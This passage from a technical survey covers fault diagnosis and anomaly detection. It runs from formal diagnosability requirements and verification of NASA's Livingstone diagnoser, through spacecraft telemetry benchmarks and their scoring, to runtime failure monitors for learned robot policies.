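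| Delay | Correctness: if the alarm is on | Completeness: if the condition occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The condition was true exactly *d* steps ago | The alarm is on exactly *d* steps later |
| Bounded | The condition was true within the last *d* steps | The alarm comes on within *d* steps |
| Finite | The condition was true at some earlier point or is true now | The alarm comes on eventually |

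For a bounded delay, the two requirements are

G(A → O≤d β) ∧ G(β → F≤d A)

G means "always", O≤d means "at some point in the last *d* steps" and F≤d means "at some point in the next *d* steps". Correctness rules out false alarms, and completeness rules out missed and late alarms. A diagnoser can change its alarms only when it receives an observation, so the full formulas apply to the alarm only at those moments.

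#### What the knowledge operator adds

Completeness is often too much to ask. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can identify until someone tries to switch it on. If the bulb stays off, even a perfect diagnoser fails the requirement. Engineers still want an alarm when the evidence exists, and they can use K to write a weaker requirement:

G((β ∧ F≤d K O≤d β) → F≤d A)

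If β occurs and the observations make this certain within *d* steps, the alarm must come on within those *d* steps. Bozzano and colleagues call a fault *trace diagnosable* in a run where the observations make its occurrence certain, and *system diagnosable* if this happens in every run in which the fault occurs.

Ordinary temporal logic can't express the weaker requirement, because each of its formulas describes one run at a time. Whether a diagnoser's observations are enough to establish a fault depends on all the other runs that would have produced the same observations.

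They also define *maximality*, which for a bounded delay is

G(K O≤d β → A)

A maximal diagnoser must have its alarm on whenever the observations prove that the condition occurred within the last *d* steps, so it can't wait until the end of the permitted delay if it has conclusive evidence earlier. Bozzano and colleagues proved that a maximal diagnoser also meets the weaker form of completeness.

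#### A leaking battery

The main example has two sensors, each with its own battery and generator. In an emergency, one battery can power both sensors. The diagnoser receives the operating mode, a rough charge level for each battery, whether the two sensors disagree, and whether the device that uses their readings is still on.

If there is at most one fault, the diagnoser can detect that the sensors disagree, but it can never identify which one is wrong.

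A leaking battery is harder to classify. While the battery is in use, its charge may fall because of a leak or because its generator has failed. But if the system switches to the other battery, the first one has no load, so it should not lose charge. If it was charged before the switch and then drains, it must be leaking. The leak is therefore trace diagnosable but not system diagnosable. The diagnoser has to store the fact that the battery was charged, so a program that uses only the latest readings would miss the leak.

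Engineers can check the requirements for a diagnoser before anyone builds it. For example, they can check whether each alarm can ever come on. If the model allows only one fault at a time, an alarm that needs two faults can never come on.

### Building a diagnoser from its requirements

Bozzano and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds a diagnoser from the model and the requirements. It works with *belief states*, each of which is a set of states the machine could be in, given the observations so far:

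1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. Add every state that the machine could reach through hidden events alone.
3. For each observable event that could come next, work out the set of states the machine could then be in.
4. Repeat the second and third steps for each new set until no new sets appear.
5. Label a set with an alarm if the alarm's condition is true in every state in the set.

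For the valve, the algorithm starts with the state "closed" and adds "stuck". Without a flow sensor, the command "open" leads to a set containing both "open" and "stuck", so the diagnoser's state remains uncertain. With the sensor, "open, flow" leads to a set containing only "open", while "open, no flow" leads to a set containing only "stuck", which triggers the alarm.

The researchers proved that the resulting diagnoser is correct and maximal. It is also complete for every diagnosable fault. On board, the diagnoser only has to move from one stored set to the next as observations arrive. Unlike Mini-ME, which also does much of its work in advance, it stores no probabilities. It raises an alarm only when the model allows no other explanation for the observations, so even one far-fetched alternative prevents an alarm.

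#### The ExoMars case

The European Space Agency funded two projects that used this approach. In the first, AUTOGEF, Thales Alenia Space tried it on a case based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, a Mars spacecraft. The model had 11 components, 10 faults and 90 bits of variables, which allow up to about 10²⁷ combinations. The algorithm produced a diagnoser with 754 states, and a model checker confirmed that it was correct.

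Most of the faults were not system diagnosable, so no diagnoser could have met a requirement to raise an alarm for every occurrence. Bozzano and colleagues say this made the weaker requirement crucial.

The second project, FAME, took timing into account. Its diagnoser sampled the sensors at regular intervals and covered three faults in each of two redundant inertial units. These faults could cause the spacecraft to lose control of its orientation. Engineers supplied a graph of how faults spread, with a minimum and maximum delay for each link. The diagnoser had 2,413 states.

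Bozzano and colleagues report that both the company and the agency gave positive evaluations. The results show that the method can handle a model of a real spacecraft, at least with 10 or fewer kinds of fault. The results don't include a flight test or a comparison with a diagnoser that engineers wrote by hand.

### Checking the diagnostic model

The requirements and the diagnoser depend on the model, so engineers also need to check the model. Pecheur's *Verification of Intelligent Control Software* describes a translator that converts Livingstone models into the input language of the SMV model checker. Translating a model by hand typically takes weeks or months, while the check takes minutes or hours. The translator also provides templates for common requirements and converts the model checker's results back into Livingstone's terms.

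Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on a model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. An early version of the model had about 10¹⁷ states, and SMV checked it in under a minute. A later version had about 10⁵⁵ states, and an improved version of SMV still checked it in minutes. As with the X-34 model, most of the difficulty came from the number of states, since every state could be reached within three transitions.

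Pecheur reports that the engineer in charge still had a steep learning curve. When a model violates a requirement, SMV gives the sequence of states that led to the violation, but an engineer has to work out which detail in those states caused it.

### Livingstone PathFinder: testing the real program

A correct model and good sensors are not enough if the diagnostic program has a bug or stops its search too early. Lindsey and Pecheur (2004), in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder*, describe a tool that runs the actual Livingstone program through many combinations of commands and faults. Each step works as follows:

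1. A driver takes the next command or fault from a script.
2. A simulator applies it and calculates the new sensor readings.
3. Livingstone receives the readings and any command, but no information about the fault.
4. Livingstone updates its candidates, and PathFinder compares them with the faults in the simulator.

PathFinder saves the state before each step so that it can return and try an alternative. For example, a script can specify three commands in a fixed order and one of three faults before, between or after them. The fault can occur at four points, so this short script covers 12 runs.

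#### What counts as an error

PathFinder offers several definitions of a wrong diagnosis. The strictest counts a diagnosis as wrong unless Livingstone's most likely candidate matches the simulator exactly. This is too strict, because the fault that has occurred may not be the most likely explanation of the readings. *Candidate matching* requires only that one of the candidates match.

*Candidate subsumption* is more lenient. It requires at least one candidate whose faults have all occurred, even if it omits others. If a valve has stuck and its position sensor has also failed, "stuck valve" and "no fault" are both acceptable. This check detects when every candidate from Livingstone includes a fault that has not occurred, but it does not detect missed faults.

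Lindsey and Pecheur ran two scripts using a 535-component Livingstone model of the X-34's propellant feed system. The baseline script combined a normal run with 29 failure cases based on the X-34 diagnosis team's tests. A larger script, which they call "random", combined commands and faults more freely.

| Script | States covered | Check | Errors | Errors that were not trivial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
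| Baseline | 89 | Matching | 27 | 4 |
| Baseline | 89 | Subsumption | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 10,216 | Matching | 9,621 | 137 |
| Random | 10,216 | Subsumption | 5 | 5 |

An error was trivial if the fault had no visible effect yet and Livingstone reported that nothing was wrong, as when a valve has stuck but hasn't received a new command. Under candidate matching, almost all the errors in the larger script were trivial. Subsumption filtered out the trivial errors and left five errors for engineers to investigate. All five came from the larger script, so the cases based on the team's own tests would not have revealed them.

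When PathFinder followed each run to its end before trying another, it covered 8,648 states and took almost three hours to find the first subsumption error. When it tried all the short runs first, it covered 154 states and took about four minutes.

#### Two errors

One error appeared when the baseline script ran on an earlier version of Livingstone. A valve that vents liquid oxygen stuck open, and a switch that reports its position also failed. None of Livingstone's candidate diagnoses matched this pair of faults. When the researchers replayed the same events without PathFinder, they got a different list.

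They traced the difference to a bug in Livingstone, which did not properly restore part of its internal data when it returned to a saved state. Its developers fixed the bug in a new release. The original error was still present in the replay. Both lists included the stuck valve by itself, but neither included the true pair.

The other error came from the larger script. A valve that sends helium into a propellant tank received a command to close but stayed open. Four of Livingstone's five candidate diagnoses were failures of the switch that reports the valve's position, each at a different time. The fifth was an unknown fault. Specialists found that they needed to adjust the model's estimates of how likely each fault was, and doing so solved the problem.

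The twin-plant method could not have found either error. It doesn't run the diagnostic program, so it can't detect a bug in restoring saved data. It also doesn't use fault probabilities, so it can't detect poor estimates of them.

PathFinder, by contrast, tests the real program, but only on the runs in its script. The larger script covered about 10,000 states, while the X-34 model has about 10⁵⁵. Only the tool's developers had run the experiments, so the results also don't show how easily other engineers could use it.

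### What a proof leaves open

In these experiments, the simulator used the same model as Livingstone. Lindsey and Pecheur acknowledge that this may look circular, but argue that assuming a perfect model is a useful way to test the diagnostic program separately. However, this means PathFinder can't find differences between the model and the real machine, which they describe as a main source of problems. They were studying how to connect a separate NASA simulator called CONFIG, but warned that more realistic simulators would probably be slower and might not be able to return to earlier states.

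A proof also applies to the machine only as far as the model matches it, and Cimatti and colleagues explicitly set aside whether it does. The model of the valve with a flow sensor, for example, assumes that the sensor always works. If the sensor can stick on "no flow", a healthy valve can also produce "open, no flow". The twin-plant method would find this critical pair if engineers added the sensor fault to the model. They could then add a switch that reports the valve's position.

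An empty tank upstream would cause the same reading even if the valve and sensor were healthy. If the model has no state for an empty tank, the diagnoser wrongly raises an alarm for a stuck valve, and a model checker can't find this error by searching the model.

The proof also assumes that labels such as "flow" and "no flow" are correct, so it doesn't cover the program that produces them from raw measurements. It doesn't cover the diagnoser's on-board code either, unless engineers extend the proof to it, as VeriPhy does for safety monitors.

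## Benchmarks on recorded data: detecting anomalies in machine telemetry

A proof about the diagnoser doesn't cover the programs that turn raw readings into labels, so engineers have to test those programs. They often test them on recorded telemetry, the measurements that a machine sends to its operators. In a benchmark, experts mark the anomalies in a recording, and researchers compare several detectors' alarms with those marks.

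### Limits, residuals and running sums

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a reading crosses a fixed limit, for example when a battery is colder than 0°C or hotter than 40°C. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, report that spacecraft operators typically have automatic alarms only for limits and known patterns, and usually find subtler anomalies by hand.

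Málek (2025) points out in *Hera AI FDIR* that limits can miss anomalies within the normal range of values. In one mission in the European Space Agency (ESA) data, all readings stayed within the range seen in normal operation during 83 of the 196 unusual events that experts marked. Even limits set exactly at the highest and lowest normal readings would have missed these events.

A battery at 30°C may be normal while charging but suspicious after hours of rest. A detector can take this into account by predicting each reading and calculating the *residual*, the difference between the measured and predicted values:

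rₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

Here yₜ is the reading at time *t* and ŷₜ is the prediction, which may come from physical equations, recent readings or commands. If the model predicts 22°C for a resting battery and the sensor reads 30°C, the residual is 8°C.

A limit on the residual is still slow to detect a small, lasting shift. Suppose the readings vary randomly around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, and a fault warms the battery by another 0.1°C. If the alarm threshold is 0.3°C, each reading then has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding it, so detection takes about 44 readings on average. A *cumulative-sum test* is faster because it adds up the evidence:

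Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*. Subtracting a small allowance *k* at each reading stops ordinary noise from building up. With k = 0.05 and h = 0.5, the sum grows by about 0.05 per reading after the shift and reaches the threshold in about 10 readings. On a healthy battery, this method raises a false alarm about once in 900 readings, slightly less often than the simple threshold. A second sum with the sign of the residual reversed detects downward shifts.

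The test relies on predictions that are correct on average. If the model always predicts 0.06°C too low, the sum will keep growing and eventually raise an alarm on a healthy battery.

### Learning what normal data look like

Writing equations for hundreds of channels takes a lot of work, so many detectors learn from past data instead. A *predictor* learns to forecast the next readings and uses the residual as before. NASA's Telemanom does this with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that keeps information from earlier readings.

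A *reconstructor* compresses a stretch of data into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. If it has learned mainly from normal data, it should rebuild familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, trained such a network to compress windows of 64 time steps into 16 numbers. Its anomaly score is the average squared error

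s = (1 / LF) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̂ᵢⱼ)²

where *L* is the number of time steps, *F* is the number of channels, xᵢⱼ is the reading of channel *j* at step *i*, and x̂ᵢⱼ is its reconstruction.

A planned manoeuvre may produce a high anomaly score the first time a spacecraft performs it, because the data are unfamiliar. A network may also miss a fault if it trained on data from a faulty machine and learned to treat the fault as normal. To reduce this risk, Alcarria and colleagues removed extreme readings before training.

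A learned detector still needs a threshold. Alcarria and colleagues fitted a curve to the highest 2% of scores in each month's calibration data and set the threshold at the value that 1% of scores should exceed. They limited changes in the threshold to 5% a month. They note that 1% is a target, not a guaranteed false alarm rate.

### Why rare anomalies produce so many false alarms

Suppose a detector checks one reading a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal readings. A day has 86,400 seconds, so operators get about 86 false alarms a day. If there is one real anomaly in a 30-day month and the detector catches it, operators get about 2,600 false alarms along with the one correct alarm. To raise only one false alarm a month, the detector would have to be wrong on just one in 2.6 million normal readings.

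Monitoring more channels makes the problem worse. The first mission in ESA's benchmark had 58 monitored channels, typically with a reading every 30 seconds, and 118 anomalies in 14 years. If each channel independently raised a false alarm on 0.1% of its readings, operators would get about 170 a day, or over 7,000 for each real anomaly.

Waiting for three bad readings in a row would remove almost all of these alarms if the errors were independent, but a burst of noise or a gap in the data can affect many consecutive readings. Kotowski and colleagues found that noise and irregular sampling caused huge numbers of false detections. On a small set of channels from the first mission, five standard methods that learned without labels all had a precision below 0.001.

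### Who decided what counted as an anomaly

NASA researchers released two widely used datasets in 2018, one from the SMAP satellite, which measures soil moisture, and one from the Mars Science Laboratory mission's Curiosity rover. They used both to test the anomaly detector Telemanom. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues describe the Curiosity data as covering five-day periods near an anomaly. Anomalies are far more common in data selected this way than in normal operation, so the data can't be used to estimate how many false alarms operators would face over a year.

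Kotowski and colleagues list four flaws that earlier critics had found in popular benchmarks. Some anomalies are so obvious that a trivial rule finds them, anomalies are unrealistically common in some benchmarks, and some labels are wrong. Many recordings also stop when the machine fails, so a detector can do well by raising alarms near the end. Similar concerns apply to data from chemical plants, and *NoBOOM*, a collection of such data that includes a running process at the company BASF, comes with an analysis of whether the data might be too easy or biased.

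ESA's benchmark, first published in 2024, uses much longer recordings from two missions.

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of recording | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Monitored channels | 58 of 76 | 47 of 100 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare but normal events | 78 | 613 |
| Share of data points marked | 1.80% | 0.58% |

Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning engineers labelled the data together. They began with the operators' anomaly reports, which usually gave only approximate times and a few of the affected channels. The machine-learning engineers then searched the full recordings, partly with detection algorithms, and found unusual events that the reports had left out. Most of these were planned manoeuvres or other intended operations, according to *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2025).

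The team called such events "rare nominal events" and labelled them separately. For example, a reset is a rare nominal event if it follows a command and an anomaly otherwise. Operators accepted an alarm the first time a detector encountered a new kind of planned event, but not after that.

To protect sensitive information, ESA hid the channels' names and what they measure. Detectors therefore can't use physical equations or match a command to a channel by name, as a program on the real spacecraft could. Some labelling errors are also inevitable in so much data. An anomaly that both the operators and the search missed is labelled as normal, so a detector that finds it loses points.

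### The dispute over scoring

The most obvious way to score a detector, counting the readings it labels correctly and incorrectly, gives one long anomaly more weight than many short ones. It also penalizes a detector for failing to mark an anomaly's full length, even though any overlap between an alarm and an anomaly is enough for operators to start an investigation.

Many researchers adopted *point adjustment*, which counts every reading in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. But it still counts false alarms one reading at a time, which gives long anomalies a large and undeserved effect on the score.

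Point adjustment can give high scores to a detector that has learned nothing about the data. Suppose a recording has 1,000 readings, including one anomaly that lasts for 100. A detector that flags 5% of readings at random will flag, on average, 5 readings in the anomaly and 45 outside it, for a precision of 10% and a recall of 5%. But it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one reading in the anomaly, and point adjustment then counts all 100 as detected. This raises recall to 100% and precision to about 69%.

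One correction is to count each anomaly once, whatever its length, instead of counting individual readings. NASA's Telemanom study promoted this approach for spacecraft. However, a detector that raises one continuous alarm for the whole recording gets a perfect score, because that alarm overlaps every anomaly and there are no separate false alarms.

ESA's benchmark closes this loophole by multiplying event precision by the share of normal time without an alarm:

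Pr = TP / (TP + FP) × TN time / normal time

TP is the number of anomalies detected, FP is the number of false alarms, and TN time is the amount of normal time that the detector correctly leaves unmarked. For the continuous alarm, the last factor is zero. The final score combines Pr with recall, Rec:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × Pr × Rec / (0.25 × Pr + Rec)

This score gives precision more weight than recall because operators complained most about false alarms. Kotowski and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weight objectively is difficult.

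The correction is fairly mild, because a detector that marks a fifth of normal time as anomalous loses only a fifth of its event precision. Such a detector's alarm would be on for almost five hours of a normal day, which few operators would accept.

ESA also scores whether a detector identifies the affected subsystems and channels, avoids repeating an alarm for the same anomaly, and finds the correct start time, in that fixed order of importance. Telemanom did badly on timing because it smooths its prediction errors over time, which often makes a detection start before the anomaly does.

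### Simple methods against deep networks

Kotowski and colleagues trained each detector on the first half of a mission and tested it on the second. They used either all channels or a small subset (6 channels for Mission 1 and 11 for Mission 2). The table gives F₀.₅ scores for four of these detectors. The five-deviation rule flags readings more than five standard deviations from the channel's average. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that are easy to separate from the rest.

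| Detector | Mission 1, subset | Mission 1, all | Mission 2, subset | Mission 2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-deviation rule | 0.253 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.241 |
| Isolation forest on time windows | <0.001 | No result | 0.949 | 0.042 |
| Telemanom, adapted by ESA | 0.178 | 0.008 | 0.224 | 0.064 |
| The same with pruning | 0.786 | 0.061 | 0.842 | 0.071 |

Neither simple nor deep methods were consistently better. On the Mission 1 subset, pruning, which discards weaker detections, mattered much more than the choice of network. It raised Telemanom's precision from 0.148 to 0.999 but cut recall from 0.894 to 0.424. All the methods did badly on the full set of Mission 1 channels, because each additional channel is another source of false alarms.

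The isolation forest's score of 0.949 is good evidence that it notices large changes, but not that it recognises faults. The score counts rare nominal events as events to detect, and the Mission 2 subset consists mainly of planned events with sudden, obvious changes. When Kotowski and colleagues counted only anomalies, no method could accurately distinguish the 9 anomalies from the many planned events.

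#### Results from 2026

ESA also ran a public competition on Mission 1 data. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that learned from labelled anomalies. It calculated statistics such as the average and slope of short segments, and compared each segment with the shapes of known anomalies. It made a prediction for each channel and combined the predictions.

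For the last step, logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored higher than an LSTM in 13 of 14 comparisons. The entry ranked first on the public part of the test data, with a score of 0.931, but third on the hidden part, with 0.853. Its developers later found that a different combination of segment lengths would have scored 0.900 on the hidden part. Choosing the version with the best public score had lowered the entry's final score, a common risk when researchers can see test scores during development.

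Alcarria and colleagues tested a method that needs no labels and retrains every month on the previous month's data. Using all channels, it scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2. ESA's best all-channel scores were 0.061 and 0.241, but these came from the second half of each mission, while the new tests covered almost all of both. The new method also merges alarms less than six hours apart.

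Two details weaken the result. The method marked about 20% of normal time in Mission 2 as anomalous. Alcarria and colleagues also chose the type of detector, a reconstructor for Mission 1 and a clustering method for Mission 2, by analyzing both complete recordings. They say the analysis did not affect any settings or thresholds, but engineers at the start of a mission could not have used later data to make that choice.

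In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.781 on all Mission 1 channels for a network that learns which channels influence each other. The best method that used no labels scored 0.065. They did not use ESA's correction for time spent in false alarm, so their scores are not comparable with ESA's. The network's reported accuracy of 0.977 also conflicts with its precision and recall, which give an accuracy of about 0.56 under the study's own formula. For another network, all five results are identical on two different missions. Until these discrepancies are resolved, the study is weak evidence that deep networks are better.

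### The 2009 diagnostic competition

The First International Diagnostic Competition, held in 2009, tested whether programs could identify faulty parts as well as detect that something was wrong. Its industrial track used recordings from an electrical power testbed at NASA's Ames Research Center. The testbed has batteries, relays and loads similar to those on a spacecraft. Engineers had injected known faults, so the organisers could check each diagnosis.

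The organisers' measures of detection included false alarms, missed faults and the time to the first alarm. They measured isolation by how long each program took to reach a diagnosis and how many parts it wrongly classified. They also measured processor time and memory use.

A separate synthetic track used standard digital circuits. *Computing Multiple Minimal Diagnoses*, by Feldman, Provan and van Gemund, describes their entry, SAFARI. Most consistency-based programs first look for conflicts, but SAFARI starts with a random set of faulty parts that would explain the readings. It then marks one part as healthy and checks whether the remaining faults still explain the readings. If they do, it keeps the change, and if not, it tries another part. After repeated failures, it saves the result and starts again from a new random set.

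In an example with seven logic gates, SAFARI starts with a guess that five gates are faulty and reduces it to two. It trades the guarantee of finding every diagnosis for speed. Feldman and colleagues report that it used about a tenth of the time and memory of its competitors, NGDE and RODON, and produced diagnoses of similar quality.

The competition also supported the prediction that a program gets the highest utility score by reporting all diagnoses with the fewest faults. If several pairs of gates explain the readings equally well, reporting only one pair is a guess. The results come from a competitor's own account of tests on artificial circuits, so they don't show how well SAFARI would handle noisy measurements from a power system.

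### Tracing alarms through a causal graph

Diagnosis programs like SAFARI need a detailed model of how each part behaves. In *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Steude (2025) proposes a method that needs much less prior knowledge. The work began with the life-support system in Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station, which produces thousands of signals.

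A neural network reconstructs the signals and calculates a separate error for each subsystem. The program compares each error with a threshold and labels the subsystem "OK" or "not OK". It then uses a causal graph, in which an arrow from one subsystem to another means that a fault in the first can affect the second. It scores each possible origin by factors such as how many "not OK" subsystems it can reach, how far away they are, and whether it is "not OK" itself. If the best candidates don't explain all the "not OK" subsystems, the program searches again.

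Suppose a pump sends coolant to a heat exchanger, which cools the cabin air, and the detector raises alarms for the heat exchanger and the air. The heat exchanger is a likely origin because a fault there would explain both alarms. The air is less likely because no arrow leads from it to the heat exchanger. A pump fault could also explain both alarms, but the pump has no alarm. If the detector missed a fault in the pump, the program could wrongly identify the heat exchanger as the origin. Feedback loops are also difficult because every subsystem in a loop can affect all the others.

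Steude tested the method on a simulated chemical plant, data from a water-treatment testbed under attack, and randomly generated systems. He concludes that it can detect anomalies in individual subsystems and find which subsystems caused a failure. The graph is easier to build than a full model, but it identifies only the subsystem, not the broken part inside it.

### Recordings do not react to alarms

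A recording can't show how responding to an alarm would have changed what happened next. An alarm two hours before a battery failure might have led the computer to switch off a heater and save the battery, or to enter safe mode unnecessarily and lose a day's observations.

Telemetry also reflects what people did during the original mission. If operators restarted an instrument an hour after a fault, the readings returned to normal partly because of the restart. A different detector might have led them to act earlier or differently, which would have changed the later readings.

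How much a delay matters also depends on who or what responds to the alarm. Kotowski and colleagues give timing a low priority because their scores are mainly for mission control on the ground, where people investigate after the data arrive. An on-board computer may have only seconds to prevent damage, so the detector with the best ESA score could be too slow for it.

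## Robot experiments: warning that a learned policy is about to fail

The detectors in the telemetry benchmarks look for unusual readings from a machine, but a robot running a learned policy can fail while all its parts work normally. A policy is a program that turns observations, such as camera images, into actions. In imitation learning, a neural network learns its policy from recorded demonstrations of a task. If the robot meets a situation that the demonstrations did not cover, the network still produces an action, possibly a bad one.

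*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) gives three reasons why learned policies become unreliable in use: the world varies endlessly, conditions differ from the training data, and errors compound. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre off target may leave a cup tilted in a way that no demonstration included. The robot's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which would take it even further from the situations it was trained on. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If each of 100 decisions had an independent 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake, about 63% of attempts would fail.

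Many of the newest policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), they succeed in up to 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones. Researchers have therefore built monitors that run alongside the policy and warn when an attempt is failing.

### Distance from the training data

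An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data a learned component was trained on. To detect such inputs, a monitor can use a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then measures how far the embedding is from those of earlier successful runs and raises an alarm if the distance is too large.

Warning of failure is difficult because a policy can often cope with unfamiliar inputs. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested this with two simulated mobile arms that close the lids of a box. When they changed the size of the box, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41%. Three embedding monitors detected every failure with the new boxes but also raised a false alarm on every success. With familiar boxes, their false alarm rates were 2–5%.

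Distance can still be a useful signal where unfamiliar situations usually lead to failure. Agia and colleagues found that an embedding monitor performed well in a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. A robot that often receives new instructions needs a more selective signal, because every new task looks unfamiliar.

### Disagreement between successive plans

Sentinel, a monitor by Agia and colleagues, combines two signals. One is whether the policy keeps changing its plan. They tested Sentinel on diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. Such a policy might plan 16 actions, carry out 8 and then plan again, so its old and new plans overlap for 8 actions.

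Comparing one old plan with one new plan would cause false alarms. A robot can reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, and random sampling may produce a left-hand plan one time and a right-hand plan the next. Sentinel therefore generates many plans at each step and compares their distributions:

η = Σᵢ D(Pᵢ, Pᵢ₊₁)

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of plans made at planning step *i*, Pᵢ₊₁ is the distribution at the next step, and D measures the difference between them over the period they share. The sum lets the monitor detect persistent jitter as well as sudden changes. With the new box sizes, this signal alone detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 7% of successes. Its alarms came 14.7 seconds into the run on average.

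The signal misses failures in which the policy consistently carries out the wrong plan. In a simulated task where the robots had to cover an object, the policy often put the cover in the wrong place without hesitating, and the signal detected only 12% of failures. How well the signal works also depends on the type of policy. In the *SAFE* experiments, it worked well on one vision-language-action model, π0-FAST, but did no better than chance on a related one, π0.

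### Lack of progress

Sentinel also checks whether the robot is getting closer to finishing the task. It prompts a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, with a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough for a robot that has stalled.

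Sentinel raises an alarm if either signal does. The table gives its results, with alarm times measured from the start of the run. For the simulated tasks, the times come from failed runs under changed conditions.

| Task | Main type of failure | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box (simulated) | Erratic movement | 100% | 13% | 14.3 s |
| Close a box (simulated) | No progress | 96% | 14% | 12.2 s |
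| Cover an object (simulated) | No progress | 88% | 11% | 8.7 s |
| Push a chair (real mobile arm) | Mixed | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

The choice of vision-language model made a large difference. GPT-4o was the most reliable on the box-closing task, but on the covered-object task it raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs, so the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet there. Both models date from 2024, and Agia and colleagues expected newer ones to do better. They also say that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not before.

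### The policy's internal activations

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. The robot computes them anyway, so a monitor that uses them adds little delay.

SAFE feeds the activations from the policy's last layer into a small network that outputs a failure score. This network learns from successful and failed runs of many tasks. In a plot of activations from the policy π0-FAST, failed runs of different tasks moved into the same region. In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

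Researchers often compare such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark, one version of SAFE averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks it had trained on and 0.78 on new ones. The best distance monitor also averaged 0.81 on familiar tasks, but only 0.74 on new ones.

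Activations show failure more clearly in some policies than in others. On familiar tasks, SAFE scored 0.90 with π0-FAST but only 0.73 with another model, OpenVLA. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) also plotted OpenVLA's activations in *ReAP* and found little separation between successful and failed runs.

#### Estimating progress from activations

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use activations to estimate how much of the task remains. Their probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to successful runs only. The training label for each moment is 1 − t/T, where *t* is the elapsed time and *T* is the length of the run, so it falls steadily from 1 to 0. While the robot works, the monitor calculates

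s = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful run)

Suppose successful runs last 20 seconds on average. After 10 seconds, half the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds its threshold. A slow run that would have succeeded can also produce a high score.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on π0.5, a newer relative of π0, in 600 simulated runs of six tasks. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the probe detected 54% of failures by three-quarters of the way through the run and 64% by the end. On average, its alarms came 60% of the way through. The probe's calculation took 0.026 milliseconds, compared with about 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates progress from video.

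The researchers also ran six tasks on a real Franka arm, including stacking blocks, putting a knife in a bowl and moving an open bag of candy. The probe was worst at detecting failures when the robot poured coffee beans. They suggest that beans can spill even when the robot's actions resemble those in training, and that a few spilled beans may be too small in the image to change the activations much.

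### Predicted consequences of the next action

The signals so far come from what has already happened or from the policy's current state. Liu and colleagues' monitor, ReAP, also estimates what the proposed actions will lead to. It has two parts:

1. A detector converts the current camera images into a short list of numbers and calculates a risk score from them. It learns from successful and failed runs.
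2. A predictor takes those numbers and the policy's proposed actions, and estimates what the numbers will be after up to 10 control steps. The detector's scoring formula then turns this estimate into a future risk.

ReAP raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold, so it can react to a dangerous movement while the scene still looks normal. To check that the predictor used the proposed actions, Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm, fell from 76% to 67%.

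#### How early the alarms came

Liu and colleagues measured warning time on LIBERO-10, a set of 10 simulated tasks. They used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began, so the times are approximate. The table gives averages over five threshold settings, and the warning times cover only detected failures. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published detection counts and balanced accuracies. Diff-DAgger, included for comparison, measures a policy's uncertainty about its actions.

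| Monitor | Policy | Failures detected | False alarms | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | OpenVLA | 81% | 27% | 8% of the run before the failure began |
| ReAP | π0 | 78% | 5% | 5% before |
| SAFE | OpenVLA | 49% | 12% | 5% after |
| SAFE | π0 | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
| Diff-DAgger | π0 | 99% | 93% | 12% before |

Diff-DAgger gave the earliest warnings by raising an alarm on almost every run. ReAP gave more useful warnings, but it interrupted more than a quarter of successful runs on OpenVLA.

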